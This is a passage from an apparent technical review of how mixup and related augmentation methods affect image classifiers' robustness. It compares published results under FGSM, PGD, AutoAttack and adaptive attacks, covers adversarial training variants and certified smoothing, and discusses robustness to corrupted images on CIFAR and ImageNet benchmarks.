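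The comparison mixes two research groups and two architectures, but the experiments by Lamb and colleagues show the same reversal under matched conditions. For the wide network on CIFAR-10, the error under FGSM is 32.6% with mixup and 41.9% with PGD training. Under 20-step PGD, the error is 99.3% with mixup and 54.9% with PGD training. Across the four combinations of dataset and network, mixup has the lower error in three under FGSM, but adversarial training has far lower error in all four under 20-step PGD.

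Much of mixup's lead over PGD training under FGSM comes from its higher accuracy before the attack. PGD training raises the wide network's error on unmodified CIFAR-10 images to 12.3%, compared with 3.3% for mixup. FGSM then increases the error of both networks by almost the same amount, 29.4 points with mixup and 29.6 with PGD training. For PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the increases are 33.9 and 34.4 points.

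On SVHN, FGSM does more damage to the mixup networks, by 1.4 points for the wide network and 7.5 points for PreActResNet18. Verma and colleagues also found that adversarial training did better than mixup on SVHN, with 72.8% accuracy under FGSM compared with 57.0%.

Verma and colleagues did not expect their method to stop an attacker who can move in any direction, but suggested that it might make attacks require more computation by forcing the attacker to search more directions. The results of Lamb and colleagues fit this idea, but the extra computation is small, because increasing the attack from one step to 20 removes nearly all of the protection.

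### Varying gains against FGSM

Even the gain against one-step attacks depends heavily on the setup. Verma and colleagues and Lamb and colleagues both attacked PreActResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, in papers that share several authors. Verma and colleagues reported 71.5% accuracy with mixup and 36.3% with standard training, while Lamb and colleagues reported 61.7% and 21.9%. Verma's team trained for 1,200 epochs and Lamb's for 200, which may explain part of the difference.

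*Puzzle Mix* (Kim, Choo and Song, 2020) tested classifiers trained with several mixing methods against FGSM attacks. The paper's own method, also called Puzzle Mix, uses the network's gradients to find the important parts of two images and mixes the images so that these parts stay visible. The table gives error rates in percent at radius 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for Tiny ImageNet.

| Training | CIFAR-100, wide network | CIFAR-100, PreActResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet, PreActResNet18 |
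|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63.9 | 88.9 | 91.9 |
| Mixup | 56.6 | 70.1 | 88.7 |
| Manifold Mixup | 60.7 | 73.1 | 89.3 |
| CutMix | 79.3 | 86.4 | 87.2 |
| AugMix | 55.6 | 77.0 | 90.0 |
| Puzzle Mix | 63.7 | 79.5 | 92.5 |

Mixup lowers the error in all three cases, by 3 to 19 points. AugMix does slightly better than mixup on the wide network without blending different photographs, so blending is not the only way to lower the error.

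High ordinary accuracy does not guarantee a gain either. Puzzle Mix had the lowest error on unmodified images among these methods in all three settings, but its FGSM error was almost the same as standard training's for the wide network and slightly higher on Tiny ImageNet. (Kim and colleagues also made a version that includes adversarial examples, which did much better under FGSM.)

CutMix gives the least consistent results. It raises the wide network's FGSM error on CIFAR-100 by 15 points over standard training, but on ImageNet, Park and colleagues found that it was more accurate under FGSM than mixup.

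The papers also disagree on whether mixup or Manifold Mixup does better. Verma and colleagues found Manifold Mixup ahead under FGSM on CIFAR-10, while Kim and colleagues found mixup ahead in all three settings. Kim and colleagues chose FGSM to match earlier mixup papers, which makes the results easier to compare. But FGSM is a weak attack, and a difference of a few points between two mixing methods may reflect how their networks curve near an image more than how many adversarial examples they have.

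### Gradient masking or a small safe radius

Good results under FGSM and poor ones under PGD have two main explanations, and both can be true of the same network. One is that mixup makes FGSM fail without removing the adversarial examples, which would be a form of gradient masking. The other is that mixup moves the nearest adversarial examples further away, but still within the 8/255 that PGD can search.

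An image with two pixels can show how. Suppose the attacker may change the first pixel by u and the second by v, each by at most 2, and the network classifies the image correctly as long as the score

$$f(u,v)=3-u+0.1v-0.5uv$$

is positive. At the original image, the score is 3. Raising u lowers the score, and so does lowering v, though only slightly. FGSM therefore moves to u = 2 and v = −2, where the score is still 2.8, and the attack fails.

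v should increase, because the term −0.5uv matters once u has increased. PGD with steps of 1 first moves in the same direction as FGSM, to (1, −1), but then recomputes the gradient and reverses the direction of v. It continues through (2, 0) and (2, 1) to (2, 2), where the score is −0.8 and the classification is wrong.

This model is robust up to a radius of about 1.7, since no smaller change makes the score negative. But FGSM fails against it at every radius, so testing with FGSM greatly overstates the model's robustness.

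In a real network, three kinds of test help to separate the two explanations: black-box attacks, more steps and smaller radii.

In the existing results, iterative white-box attacks on mixup networks work better than black-box attacks, which use examples made on another network. On ImageNet, the iterative attack caused 99.6% error on the mixup network when it used that network's own gradients and 40.9% when it used a standard network's. The ordinary mixup networks that Yang, Khanna and colleagues tested were also much weaker against white-box PGD than against a transfer attack. The mixup network's own gradients are therefore useful to an attacker who computes them repeatedly.

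In *Mixup Inference*, Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019) attacked a ResNet-50 trained with mixup, using PGD with a radius of 8/255 on 1,000 test images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 3.6% after 10 steps, 3.2% after 50 and 3.1% after 200. On CIFAR-100 it was 5.5%, 5.3% and 5.2%. Accuracy barely fell after the first 10 steps, which would normally suggest that the attack had succeeded on nearly every image for which an adversarial example exists within that radius.

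But the same paper also ran targeted attacks, which try to make the network choose a particular wrong class. Under these, accuracy on both datasets was 1% or less, even with only 10 steps. Targeted attacks are harder, since any wrong class counts as success for an untargeted one. Adversarial examples therefore existed for most of the images that survived 200 untargeted steps, but the untargeted attack failed to find them. This looks like mild gradient masking, which adding steps to the untargeted attack did not reveal. For a network trained with both mixup and adversarial examples, the targeted attack was less effective, as expected, with accuracy of 61.9% compared with 42.5% under the 200-step untargeted attack.

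Verma and colleagues ran another check, recommended by Athalye and colleagues, using an attack with no limit on the radius, which should always succeed. After 200 steps of unbounded PGD, accuracy was 1% for the mixup network and 0% for Manifold Mixup. They concluded that gradient masking was not the main reason for their FGSM results. The check does rule out gradients that are useless to an attack, but the two-pixel model also passes it. PGD easily succeeds against that model, even though the model appears robust to FGSM at any radius.

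Almost all the tests use perturbation radii of 8/255 or 4/255, and PGD defeats mixup networks at both. If mixup provides a safe region, its radius must be below 4/255 for most images.

Such a region could still be larger than a standard network's. Suppose the nearest adversarial examples are at 0.5/255 for a standard network and 1/255 for a mixup network. Mixup would have doubled the distance, but both networks would have zero accuracy at 4/255 and 8/255. PGD at 0.75/255 would fool the standard network on every image and the mixup network on none. The best evidence would be a curve of robust accuracy from zero to about 2/255 for otherwise identical networks, using targeted and untargeted attacks. An attack that looks for the smallest harmful change to each image would give the same information directly.

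The theorem's radius may be much smaller than 8/255, so a failure at 8/255 does not contradict the theorem, nor does a success against FGSM at that size confirm it.

Mixup most likely makes the loss around an image harder for a single gradient step to exploit, and it may also move the nearest adversarial examples slightly further away. The first effect is well supported, since PGD finds many adversarial examples that FGSM misses. The second is plausible but mostly unmeasured.

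None of these results comes from AutoAttack. Because AutoAttack includes a targeted attack, it would probably leave a mixup network with about 1% accuracy or less on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The five other augmentations that Yoo and Yoon tested in 2025 also gave almost no protection at this radius. The gain against one-step attacks may be different for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, than for the convolutional networks tested here.

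### Mixing at test time

Pang and colleagues argued that mixup training alone wastes some of its potential. A mixup network has learned how to respond to blended images, but at test time it normally sees only unblended ones. Their defence, mixup inference, blends the test image x with a randomly chosen clean image x_s, classifies the blend, and repeats this with other clean images. The final prediction is the average

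$$F_{\text{MI}}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}F\big(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x_{s,k}\big),$$

with a fixed λ, usually 0.5 or 0.6, and N = 30 in their experiments.

If x contains an adversarial perturbation δ, the blend contains only λδ. With λ = 0.5, a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to 4/255. The attacker also designed the perturbation for x rather than the blend, which may make it less effective.

Suppose an attacker has changed a picture of a cat so that a ten-class network classifies it as a dog. The main version of the defence uses clean images from the nine classes other than dog. If the network behaved perfectly linearly and the perturbation lost all its effect, at λ = 0.5 the cat class would get an average probability of 0.5 from the test image plus 0.5/9 from the clean images, or about 56%. The other eight classes would get about 6% each and dog would get 0%, so the prediction would be correct.

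Real networks are less linear, and on CIFAR-10 the blending in this version of mixup inference lowered a mixup network's accuracy on unmodified images from 93.8% to 83.9%. It raised accuracy under 200-step untargeted PGD from 3.1% to 18.3%. With a network given standard training, accuracy under the same attack reached only 6.1%, which supports the idea that the defence makes use of what a network learns from mixup training.

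However, simpler random changes to the input worked about as well. Random cropping and resizing gave the mixup network 28.3% accuracy under the same attack, with a similar loss of accuracy on unmodified images. A more complex version of mixup inference, which first tests whether an input is adversarial, reached 30.7%.

These numbers come from attackers who did not know about the defence and computed their perturbations against the bare network. The defence then processed the perturbed inputs. A realistic attacker would look for a perturbation that still works after blending. Pang and colleagues tested an attack adapted to the defence and still found an improvement in robustness.

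Tramèr and colleagues (2020) re-examined this result in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They were suspicious because the adapted attack had done little better than the unaware one against an adversarially trained network, although knowing about a defence should normally help a lot. They found in the released code that the adapted attack computed several separate perturbations and averaged them at the end. Each perturbation came from an attack that was already failing, so the average was unlikely to be much better.

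They instead included the blending in the attack, so that every step accounted for how the defence would treat the image. They evaluated the original paper's strongest base network, which had been trained with a combination of mixup and adversarial examples.

| Network and attack, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without mixup inference | 42.5% |
| With it, attacker unaware of the defence | 63.4% |
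| With it, original adapted attack | about 57% |
| With it, attack by Tramèr and colleagues | 43.9% |

Mixup inference appeared to add 21 percentage points of accuracy until a better attack reduced the gain to 1.4. Tramèr and colleagues thought more steps or repetitions would probably lower the accuracy further, but they did not try because each step against this defence takes a lot of computation.

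They did not repeat the test on a network trained with mixup alone. Before blending, such a network has about 3% accuracy, compared with 42.5% for the network they tested. If blending adds as little to its accuracy against an attacker who expects it, the mixup-only network would have almost no robustness at 8/255.

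## Mixup combined with adversarial training

Mixup alone gives almost no protection against iterative attacks at the usual perturbation radii. Adversarial training does protect against them, but it makes a network less accurate on unmodified images and tends to overfit. Researchers have therefore added mixup to adversarial training to try to fix one or both problems. The combination can recover much of the lost accuracy, but it improves robustness to strong attacks little or not at all.

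### How adversarial training works and what it costs

Adversarial training is a min–max problem in which the attacker tries to maximise the loss within the allowed radius and the defender looks for weights that minimise this maximum. For each batch of images, PGD searches for perturbations that raise the current network's loss. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, which keep their correct labels. Perturbations that worked against the old weights may fail against the new ones, so every batch needs a new attack.

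Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, a training iteration with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. According to Awais, Zhou and colleagues, in *MixACM*, total training takes about seven times as long as ordinary training.

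Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unattacked images. In the experiments of Lamb and colleagues on CIFAR-10, it more than doubled the clean error of both networks. One explanation, which Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020) recount in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, is that adversarial training teaches the network to ignore some patterns that help to classify ordinary images, because an attacker can easily reverse them with a small change.

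### Interpolated adversarial training

Lamb and colleagues tried to recover the lost accuracy with interpolated adversarial training. For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. It mixes the clean images and their labels, and computes the loss on the blends.
2. It attacks each original, unmixed image with PGD.
3. It mixes the attacked images with one another, mixes their labels in the same way, and computes the loss on these blends.
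4. It averages the two losses and updates the weights.

With x̂ for an attacked image, the total loss is

$$L=\tfrac12\,\ell\big(f(\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j),\tilde y\big)+\tfrac12\,\ell\big(f(\lambda\hat x_i+(1-\lambda)\hat x_j),\tilde y\big),$$

averaged over pairs and mixing weights. The adversarial training used for comparison also gave half its weight to clean images, so the two methods differ only in the mixing. Both used a seven-step PGD attack with radius 8/255, and mixup had α = 1. The table gives error rates in percent.

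| Data and network | Training | No attack | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide | Adversarial | 12.32 | 50.97 | 54.87 |
| | Interpolated, mixup | 6.45 | 49.88 | 54.89 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet18 | Adversarial | 14.12 | 57.76 | 61.00 |
| | Interpolated, mixup | 10.12 | 55.43 | 61.62 |
| SVHN, wide | Adversarial | 6.14 | 46.97 | 53.47 |
| | Interpolated, mixup | 3.47 | 45.74 | 58.40 |
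| | Interpolated, Manifold Mixup | 3.38 | 42.61 | 52.79 |
| SVHN, PreActResNet18 | Adversarial | 5.27 | 47.00 | 54.40 |
| | Interpolated, mixup | 3.63 | 47.69 | 54.62 |

For the wide network on CIFAR-10, mixing nearly halves the clean error and leaves the error under 20-step PGD unchanged. The exception is the wide network on SVHN, where the mixup version does slightly better than adversarial training alone against seven attack steps, the number used in training, but about five points worse against 20. The Manifold Mixup version does not have this problem.

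Lamb and colleagues also varied the attack's radius and number of steps on PreActResNet18. At a radius of 2/255, interpolated training had an error of 25.6%, compared with 28.5% for adversarial training, but at 10/255 interpolated training was worse, with 78.5% compared with 74.7%. Its lead at the small radius comes from its lower clean error, because the attack at 2/255 raised the error by 15.5 points for interpolated training and 14.4 for adversarial training. At 5/255, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 1,000 raised the error of interpolated training only from 44.2% to 45.6%.

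They suggest two reasons for the better clean accuracy. Mixing creates new training examples, and adversarial training seems to need more examples than ordinary training. Mixing may also make the network discard irrelevant detail. To test this second explanation, they froze the representations learned by trained networks and trained a small network on them to fit random labels for 10,000 examples. The small network fitted 97% of the labels using representations from adversarial training, but only 71% using those from interpolated training with Manifold Mixup. This result fits the explanation, but does not show that discarding detail raised the accuracy.

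The paper also extends the 2020 theorem on mixup and adversarial loss. For a two-class ReLU network without biases that classifies all its attacked training images correctly, the mixed adversarial loss is approximately an upper bound on the loss when a second perturbation is added to the one PGD found. The radius of the second perturbation follows the original theorem's formula, and most of the original limitations still apply. The theorem concerns training loss and does not compare the two methods, so the SVHN result does not contradict it.

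All these experiments predate AutoAttack. Lamb and colleagues checked for gradient masking and found no sign of it. Transfer attacks were weaker than white-box attacks, and attacks with a very large radius always succeeded. But neither check would detect a network that resists cross-entropy PGD better than it resists other attacks.

Interpolated training still has to generate adversarial examples, so it doesn't reduce the computation they require. In 2021, Awais and colleagues used mixup to avoid most of that computation when an adversarially trained network already exists. Their method feeds blended images to this "teacher" and to a new "student" network, and trains the student to activate its internal channels in the same proportions as the teacher. They report robustness comparable to the leading methods of the time, with higher clean accuracy. The method needs adversarial examples only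 once, to train the teacher.

### Adversarial vertex mixup

Adversarial vertex mixup, the method of Lee and colleagues, trains a network on random points between an image and its "adversarial vertex", rather than on blends of two training images. To find the vertex, the method computes an adversarial perturbation δ for the image x and then moves further in the same direction. In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, the vertex is x + 2δ.

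The label changes from a probability of 1 for the correct class at the original image to 0.1 for each of the ten classes at the vertex, which represents complete uncertainty. The ordinary adversarial example lies halfway, so its label gives the correct class 0.55 and each other class 0.05. Adversarial training would instead give the correct class a probability of 1 for that example. Lee and colleagues argue that this leads the network to overfit features that happen to look reliable in a limited training set.

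They compared the method with adversarial training and with label smoothing, which moves some probability from the correct class to the others. Their attacks included a version of PGD that replaces cross-entropy with the Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss, which is based on differences between class scores. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | CW, 20 steps |
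|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 86.9 | 62.7 | 46.3 | 47.4 |
| Adversarial, label smoothing | 87.3 | 66.1 | 50.9 | 50.6 |
| Adversarial vertex mixup | 93.2 | 78.3 | 58.2 | 53.6 |

The method's gain over adversarial training is 11.9 points under PGD but only 6.3 when the attack uses the CW loss, so nearly half of the gain depends on which loss the attacker picks. Label smoothing without interpolation provides about half of the remaining 6.3 points. Lee and colleagues warn that the method may not withstand attacks unlike those used in training, and say that this problem is worse on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

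They also combined it with Feature Scatter, an adversarial training method that uses the relationships between images to create perturbations. On CIFAR-10 the combination had 82.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 71.9% under the CW version. On CIFAR-100 its accuracy was 78.6% on clean images and 78.9% under FGSM. These numbers are weak evidence of robustness, because FGSM made the classifier slightly more accurate and so was clearly not finding the worst perturbations.

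### Optimising the blend against the network

Interpolated training attacks each image before mixing, which weakens the perturbations. If the attack raises a pixel by 8/255 in one image and lowers the same pixel by 8/255 in the other, the changes cancel in an equal blend. *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) instead attacks the blend. It perturbs both images at once and adjusts the mixing weight λ to push the network's prediction as far as possible from the mixed label.

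They compared this with mixing first and then attacking the mixed images, and with attacking first and then mixing, which is interpolated adversarial training without its clean loss. The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a shortened version of AutoAttack in the last column. On the network where they tried both versions, accuracy was 48.6% under the full version and 48.7% under the shortened one.

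| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, no mixing | 83.3 | 49.8 | 47.3 |
| Mix, then attack | 78.5 | 51.9 | 47.1 |
| Attack, then mix | 82.5 | 49.7 | 46.6 |
| Joint attack, λ fixed | 80.5 | 52.2 | 48.2 |
| Joint attack, λ optimised | 79.8 | 54.0 | 48.7 |

The full method gains 4.2 points over adversarial training under PGD but only 1.4 under AutoAttack, and it lowers clean accuracy by 3.5 points. With a larger network, WideResNet-34, it reaches 52.7% under full AutoAttack, compared with 52.0% for adversarial training. This evaluation is much stronger than those used for the two earlier methods, and the gain is smaller than the one reported for adversarial vertex mixup. On CIFAR-100, Bunk and colleagues report a gain of about four points, but they tested only under PGD, so the gain may also be smaller under AutoAttack.

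Attacking images and then mixing them did not improve clean accuracy here. This suggests that the large gain in interpolated adversarial training comes from mixing clean images, not adversarial ones, although the two papers used different training settings.

When λ is fixed, perturbing two images before mixing them reaches exactly the same blends as mixing first and perturbing the blend. If each image can change by at most ε per pixel, so can their blend, and the attacker can produce any such change in the blend by applying the same perturbation to both images. Bunk and colleagues attribute their improvement to an attacker who can explore more of the space between images, but this cannot explain the 1.1-point difference between these two rows, which must come from how the search proceeds, other details of training, or chance. The attacker reaches new blends only by changing λ, which adds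 0.5 points under AutoAttack.

*What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) also finds that mixing clean images gives more robustness but less clean accuracy than mixing adversarial ones, and that neither improves adversarial training when used directly. It attributes this to adversarially trained networks relying mainly on broad, low-frequency patterns, while mixup and CutMix encourage attention to fine detail.

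### Robust overfitting

Training for longer rarely does much harm in ordinary training, but adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust test accuracy starts to decline soon after the first cut in the learning rate, even as the error on attacked training images keeps falling. Test error under attack rose from 43.2% to 51.4% on CIFAR-10, and from 62.7% to 85.5% on ImageNet at a perturbation radius of 4/255.

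Their remedy was early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training where robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. This matched most of the gains that newer training methods had claimed. For example, plain adversarial training with early stopping did about as well as TRADES, a variant that separately penalises errors on clean images and changes in the prediction under attack.

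Mixup reduces overfitting in ordinary training, so Rice and colleagues tested whether it would do the same in adversarial training. With the best mixing strength they tried, α = 1.4, a PreActResNet18 had an error under attack of 49.1% at the end of training, compared with 46.9% for early stopping without mixup. Weak mixing did not prevent robust overfitting, and strong mixing made the network underfit the data.

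Combining mixup with early stopping did not clearly help either. The lowest error at any point in training was 46.3% with mixup and 46.7% without it. This difference means little, because the mixup network's error varied by more than 0.4 points between its last few epochs. Only extra images clearly helped. Adding 500,000 images labelled by a standard classifier reduced the lowest error to 40.2%.

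Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, made mixing more useful by combining it with weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses that average at test time. Averaging works somewhat like a vote among many versions of the network, and it works best when the versions are equally good but make different mistakes. If robust overfitting occurs, the later versions are worse and make the averaged network less robust. Mixup prevents that decline, even though its individual versions are less robust than the best ones from training without it.

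The baseline, a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with weight averaging and ordinary random cropping, had 54.4% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255. Mixup raised this by 0.9 percentage points and CutMix by 3.1. The evaluation used the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack and a strong attack that targets each wrong class, so these gains are more credible than gains measured with PGD alone.

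Mixup did best at α = 0.2, where most blends are close to one of the original images, and its robust accuracy fell steadily as α grew. CutMix did best with a large pasted square, 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel-wide image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys the fine structure of both images, while pasting leaves it intact within each region. They also found that other operations altering fine structure, such as inverting the colours, reduced robustness.

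The CutMix result held for all six networks tested, with gains between 1.8 and 3.6 points. On SVHN the gain was only 0.5 points, as expected, because those photographs often contain several digits and a pasted patch can contain the wrong one.

### SmoothMix and certified robustness

Certified robustness does not depend on how good an attack is, because it rests on a proof that no perturbation within some radius can change the prediction. A common way to get such a proof for a large network is randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random Gaussian noise added and returns the most frequent answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p > ½ of all noisy copies get that answer, the prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

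$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For σ = 0.5, a share of 90% certifies a radius of 0.64, and 99% certifies 1.16. In practice, one estimates p from a large sample, so the certificate holds with high probability.

In *SmoothMix*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2021) noticed that smoothed classifiers are often more confident about adversarial examples than about the original images. On CIFAR-10, average confidence in the correct class was 66% on the original images, while average confidence in the leading wrong class was 82% after an attack with an ℓ2 radius of 5. High confidence gives these wrong predictions a large certified radius, which leaves less room for the correct prediction nearby.

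SmoothMix trains the network to be less confident as an image moves in an adversarial direction. It follows the gradient away from the image, without a fixed radius, and gives the endpoint a uniform label. It then trains on points up to halfway between the image and this endpoint, with labels that shift from the network's own prediction towards the uniform label. As in adversarial vertex mixup, both ends of the blend come from the same image.

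On CIFAR-10, SmoothMix raised the average certified radius from the previous best of 0.720 to 0.737. This 2.4% improvement is much smaller than the gains reported for some mixing methods under PGD, but gradient masking cannot have produced it. The result is not evidence for ordinary mixup, because SmoothMix needs an attack to choose the mixing direction and noise to obtain the guarantee.

### The best results on RobustBench

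Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, rank published models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if somebody finds one. In May 2026 their tables listed these as the most robust models:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, by Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
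| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L, trained with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The CIFAR-10 model uses adversarial training with the TRADES loss and a ten-step attack. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on 300 million synthetic images from generative models, with weight averaging and mild label smoothing. They do not list mixup among the main training settings. The other models in the top five also rank there mainly because of better synthetic data, changes in architecture, or adjustments to a network after training.

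Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90% however much compute is used for training. In a small test, people also reached only about 90% on attacked images, because some perturbations changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fit. The 82.3% that adversarial vertex mixup and Feature Scatter reached under PGD is well above the best CIFAR-10 result under AutoAttack, so it more likely reflects a weak attack than real robustness.

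The leading ImageNet model is a Swin-L transformer. *MIMIR* (2023) first trains it to reconstruct images with missing parts, then fine-tunes it with adversarial training. The model leads the next one, also a Swin-L, by only 0.12 points. The RobustBench tables do not list data augmentation, so it is unclear from them how many of the ImageNet models used mixup.

On CIFAR-10, the highest-ranked model with a mixing method in its name is eleventh, with 66.56% robust accuracy. It uses CutMix and extra training images. An earlier model with the same architecture, also trained on extra images but without CutMix in its name, has 65.87%. The difference is 0.7 points, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues gained 2.9 points from CutMix on this architecture without extra images. The two ranked models may differ in other ways, but we would expect a smaller gain if mixing helps mainly by reducing robust overfitting,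 because a network that trains on 300 million extra images already overfits much less.

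## Mixup on corrupted images

Mixup makes networks more accurate on images degraded by noise, blur, weather or digital processing, usually by two to seven percentage points. These tests involve no attacker, so gradient masking cannot inflate the gains. Methods designed for corrupted images usually improve accuracy much more. The best known of them, AugMix, does not blend different photographs.

### Mixup and AugMix under the same conditions

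Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, trained four network architectures with several augmentation methods and tested them on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. The training data included none of the 15 benchmark corruptions. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over the four architectures. AutoAugment applies combinations of image operations that an automated search selected for high accuracy on uncorrupted images.

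| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4 | 29.0 | 55.6 |
| Mixup | 5.2 | 23.5 | 52.6 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 30.3 | 55.5 |
| AutoAugment | 5.0 | 26.0 | 52.5 |
| Adversarial training | 17.3 | 27.2 | 55.2 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 38.3 |

Mixup reduces error by 5.5 points (19% relative) on CIFAR-10-C, but by only 3.0 points (5% relative) on CIFAR-100-C. Every architecture improves, by 4.6 to 6.2 points on CIFAR-10-C and by 2.0 to 3.9 points on CIFAR-100-C. AugMix reduces error by more than half on CIFAR-10-C and by just under a third on CIFAR-100-C.

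Adversarial training does slightly better than standard training on both corrupted datasets. Adversarially trained networks lose less accuracy to corruption than standard networks do, but their error on clean images is three times as high.

The training setups were identical except for weight decay, which was five times weaker for mixup, in line with earlier work on the method.

### How AugMix works

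AugMix blends an image with altered versions of itself. It makes three altered versions, each by applying a chain of one to three random operations, such as rotating, shearing or posterising (reducing the number of brightness levels). It then forms

$$x_{\text{AugMix}} = m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{k=1}^{3}w_k\,c_k(x),$$

where c_k(x) is the result of chain k. The weights w_k are random and add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1.

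For a photograph of a cat, with m = 0.4 and weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the final picture is 40% original photograph, 30% first altered version, 18% second and 12% third. Everything in it comes from the same cat, so the label stays "cat". Mixup would instead blend the cat with, say, a dog, and divide the label between them.

Blending also limits the damage from these operations. A long chain of them can make a picture unrecognisable, but AugMix always keeps part of the original visible. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues left out operations that overlap with the test corruptions, such as contrast changes, brightness changes, noise and blur.

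AugMix also adds a consistency loss. For each image, the network makes three predictions: one for the original and one for each of two different AugMix pictures. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three predictions are from their average M:

$$\text{JS}=\tfrac13\big(\text{KL}(p_1\|M)+\text{KL}(p_2\|M)+\text{KL}(p_3\|M)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 90% for the original image, 60% for one AugMix picture and 30% for the other, with the rest going to "dog", the divergence among the three predictions is 0.137. It is zero if all three agree. The consistency loss penalises only disagreement because it does not use the label, while the ordinary loss on the original image trains the network to predict the correct class.

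Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues measured how much each component contributed on one of the four architectures, a wide residual network. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9 | 53.3 |
| Mixup | 22.3 | 50.4 |
| One random chain | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One random chain, consistency loss | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Blended chains | 13.1 | 39.8 |
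| Blended chains, consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2 | 35.9 |

A single chain of random operations, without blending, reduces error on CIFAR-10-C by 9.9 points, about twice as much as mixup does. Blending several chains reduces it by another 3.9 points, and adding the consistency loss reduces it by 1.9 more. The random operations alone therefore account for just under half of AugMix's advantage over mixup.

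The blending may help because it imitates some corruptions. *PRIME* (2021), which proposes a related method, shows that a slightly shifted and sheared copy laid over the original looks like defocus or motion blur. Blending an image with a solarised copy, in which the bright areas are inverted, gives something like impulse noise. AugMix can therefore expose a network to approximations of the test corruptions even though it contains no blur or noise operation.

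Adding mixup to AugMix raised the error on CIFAR-10-C from 11.2% to 13.3%. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues suggest that more mixing creates more images that resemble a class missing from their label.

### PixMix and other safety measures

*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a paper from a largely different group, mixes training images with pictures that belong to no class. These are drawn from a set of 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are images generated to strongly activate particular units of a neural network. PixMix starts from a training image, which it alters half of the time with a random operation. It then performs up to four rounds of mixing, each of which adds or multiplies in the pixel values of either a picture from this set or an altered copy of the training image. The label does not change, so the network has to learn to ignore the added patterns.

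They compared the methods on five measures, using a wide residual network. Each table cell gives the CIFAR-10 result first and the CIFAR-100 result second, in percent. Higher is better for anomaly detection, and lower is better for the other measures.

| Measure | Standard | Mixup | CutMix | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error on corrupted images | 26.4 / 50.0 | 21.0 / 48.0 | 26.5 / 51.5 | 12.4 / 35.4 | 9.5 / 30.5 |
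| Changed predictions | 3.4 / 10.7 | 2.9 / 9.5 | 3.5 / 12.0 | 1.7 / 6.5 | 1.7 / 5.7 |
| Error under PGD | 91.3 / 96.8 | 93.3 / 97.4 | 92.1 / 97.0 | 86.8 / 95.6 | 82.1 / 92.9 |
| Calibration error, corrupted images | 22.7 / 31.2 | 12.1 / 13.0 | 18.6 / 29.3 | 9.4 / 18.8 | 3.7 / 8.1 |
| Anomaly detection | 91.9 / 77.7 | 88.2 / 71.7 | 92.0 / 74.4 | 89.2 / 84.9 | 97.0 / 89.3 |

The table shows results for AugMix without its consistency loss, because that loss needs about three times the memory. PixMix has the lowest error on corrupted images and is the only method in the table that beats standard training on every measure for both datasets.

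The PGD test used 20 steps at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, smaller than the 4/255 and 8/255 used in most other attacks on mixup networks. Even at this radius, the mixup networks made slightly more errors than the standard ones. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to zero with every method. If mixup moves the nearest adversarial examples further away, they must still be within 2/255 of nearly all images. A network can therefore become more robust to corruption without becoming more robust to attacks.

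"Changed predictions" measures how often the network's prediction switches between consecutive frames as an image gradually changes, for example by becoming brighter. Mixup makes predictions somewhat steadier on average. In *NoisyMix*'s ImageNet experiments, it reduced switching under noise but increased it when the image shifted sideways, rotated or tilted.

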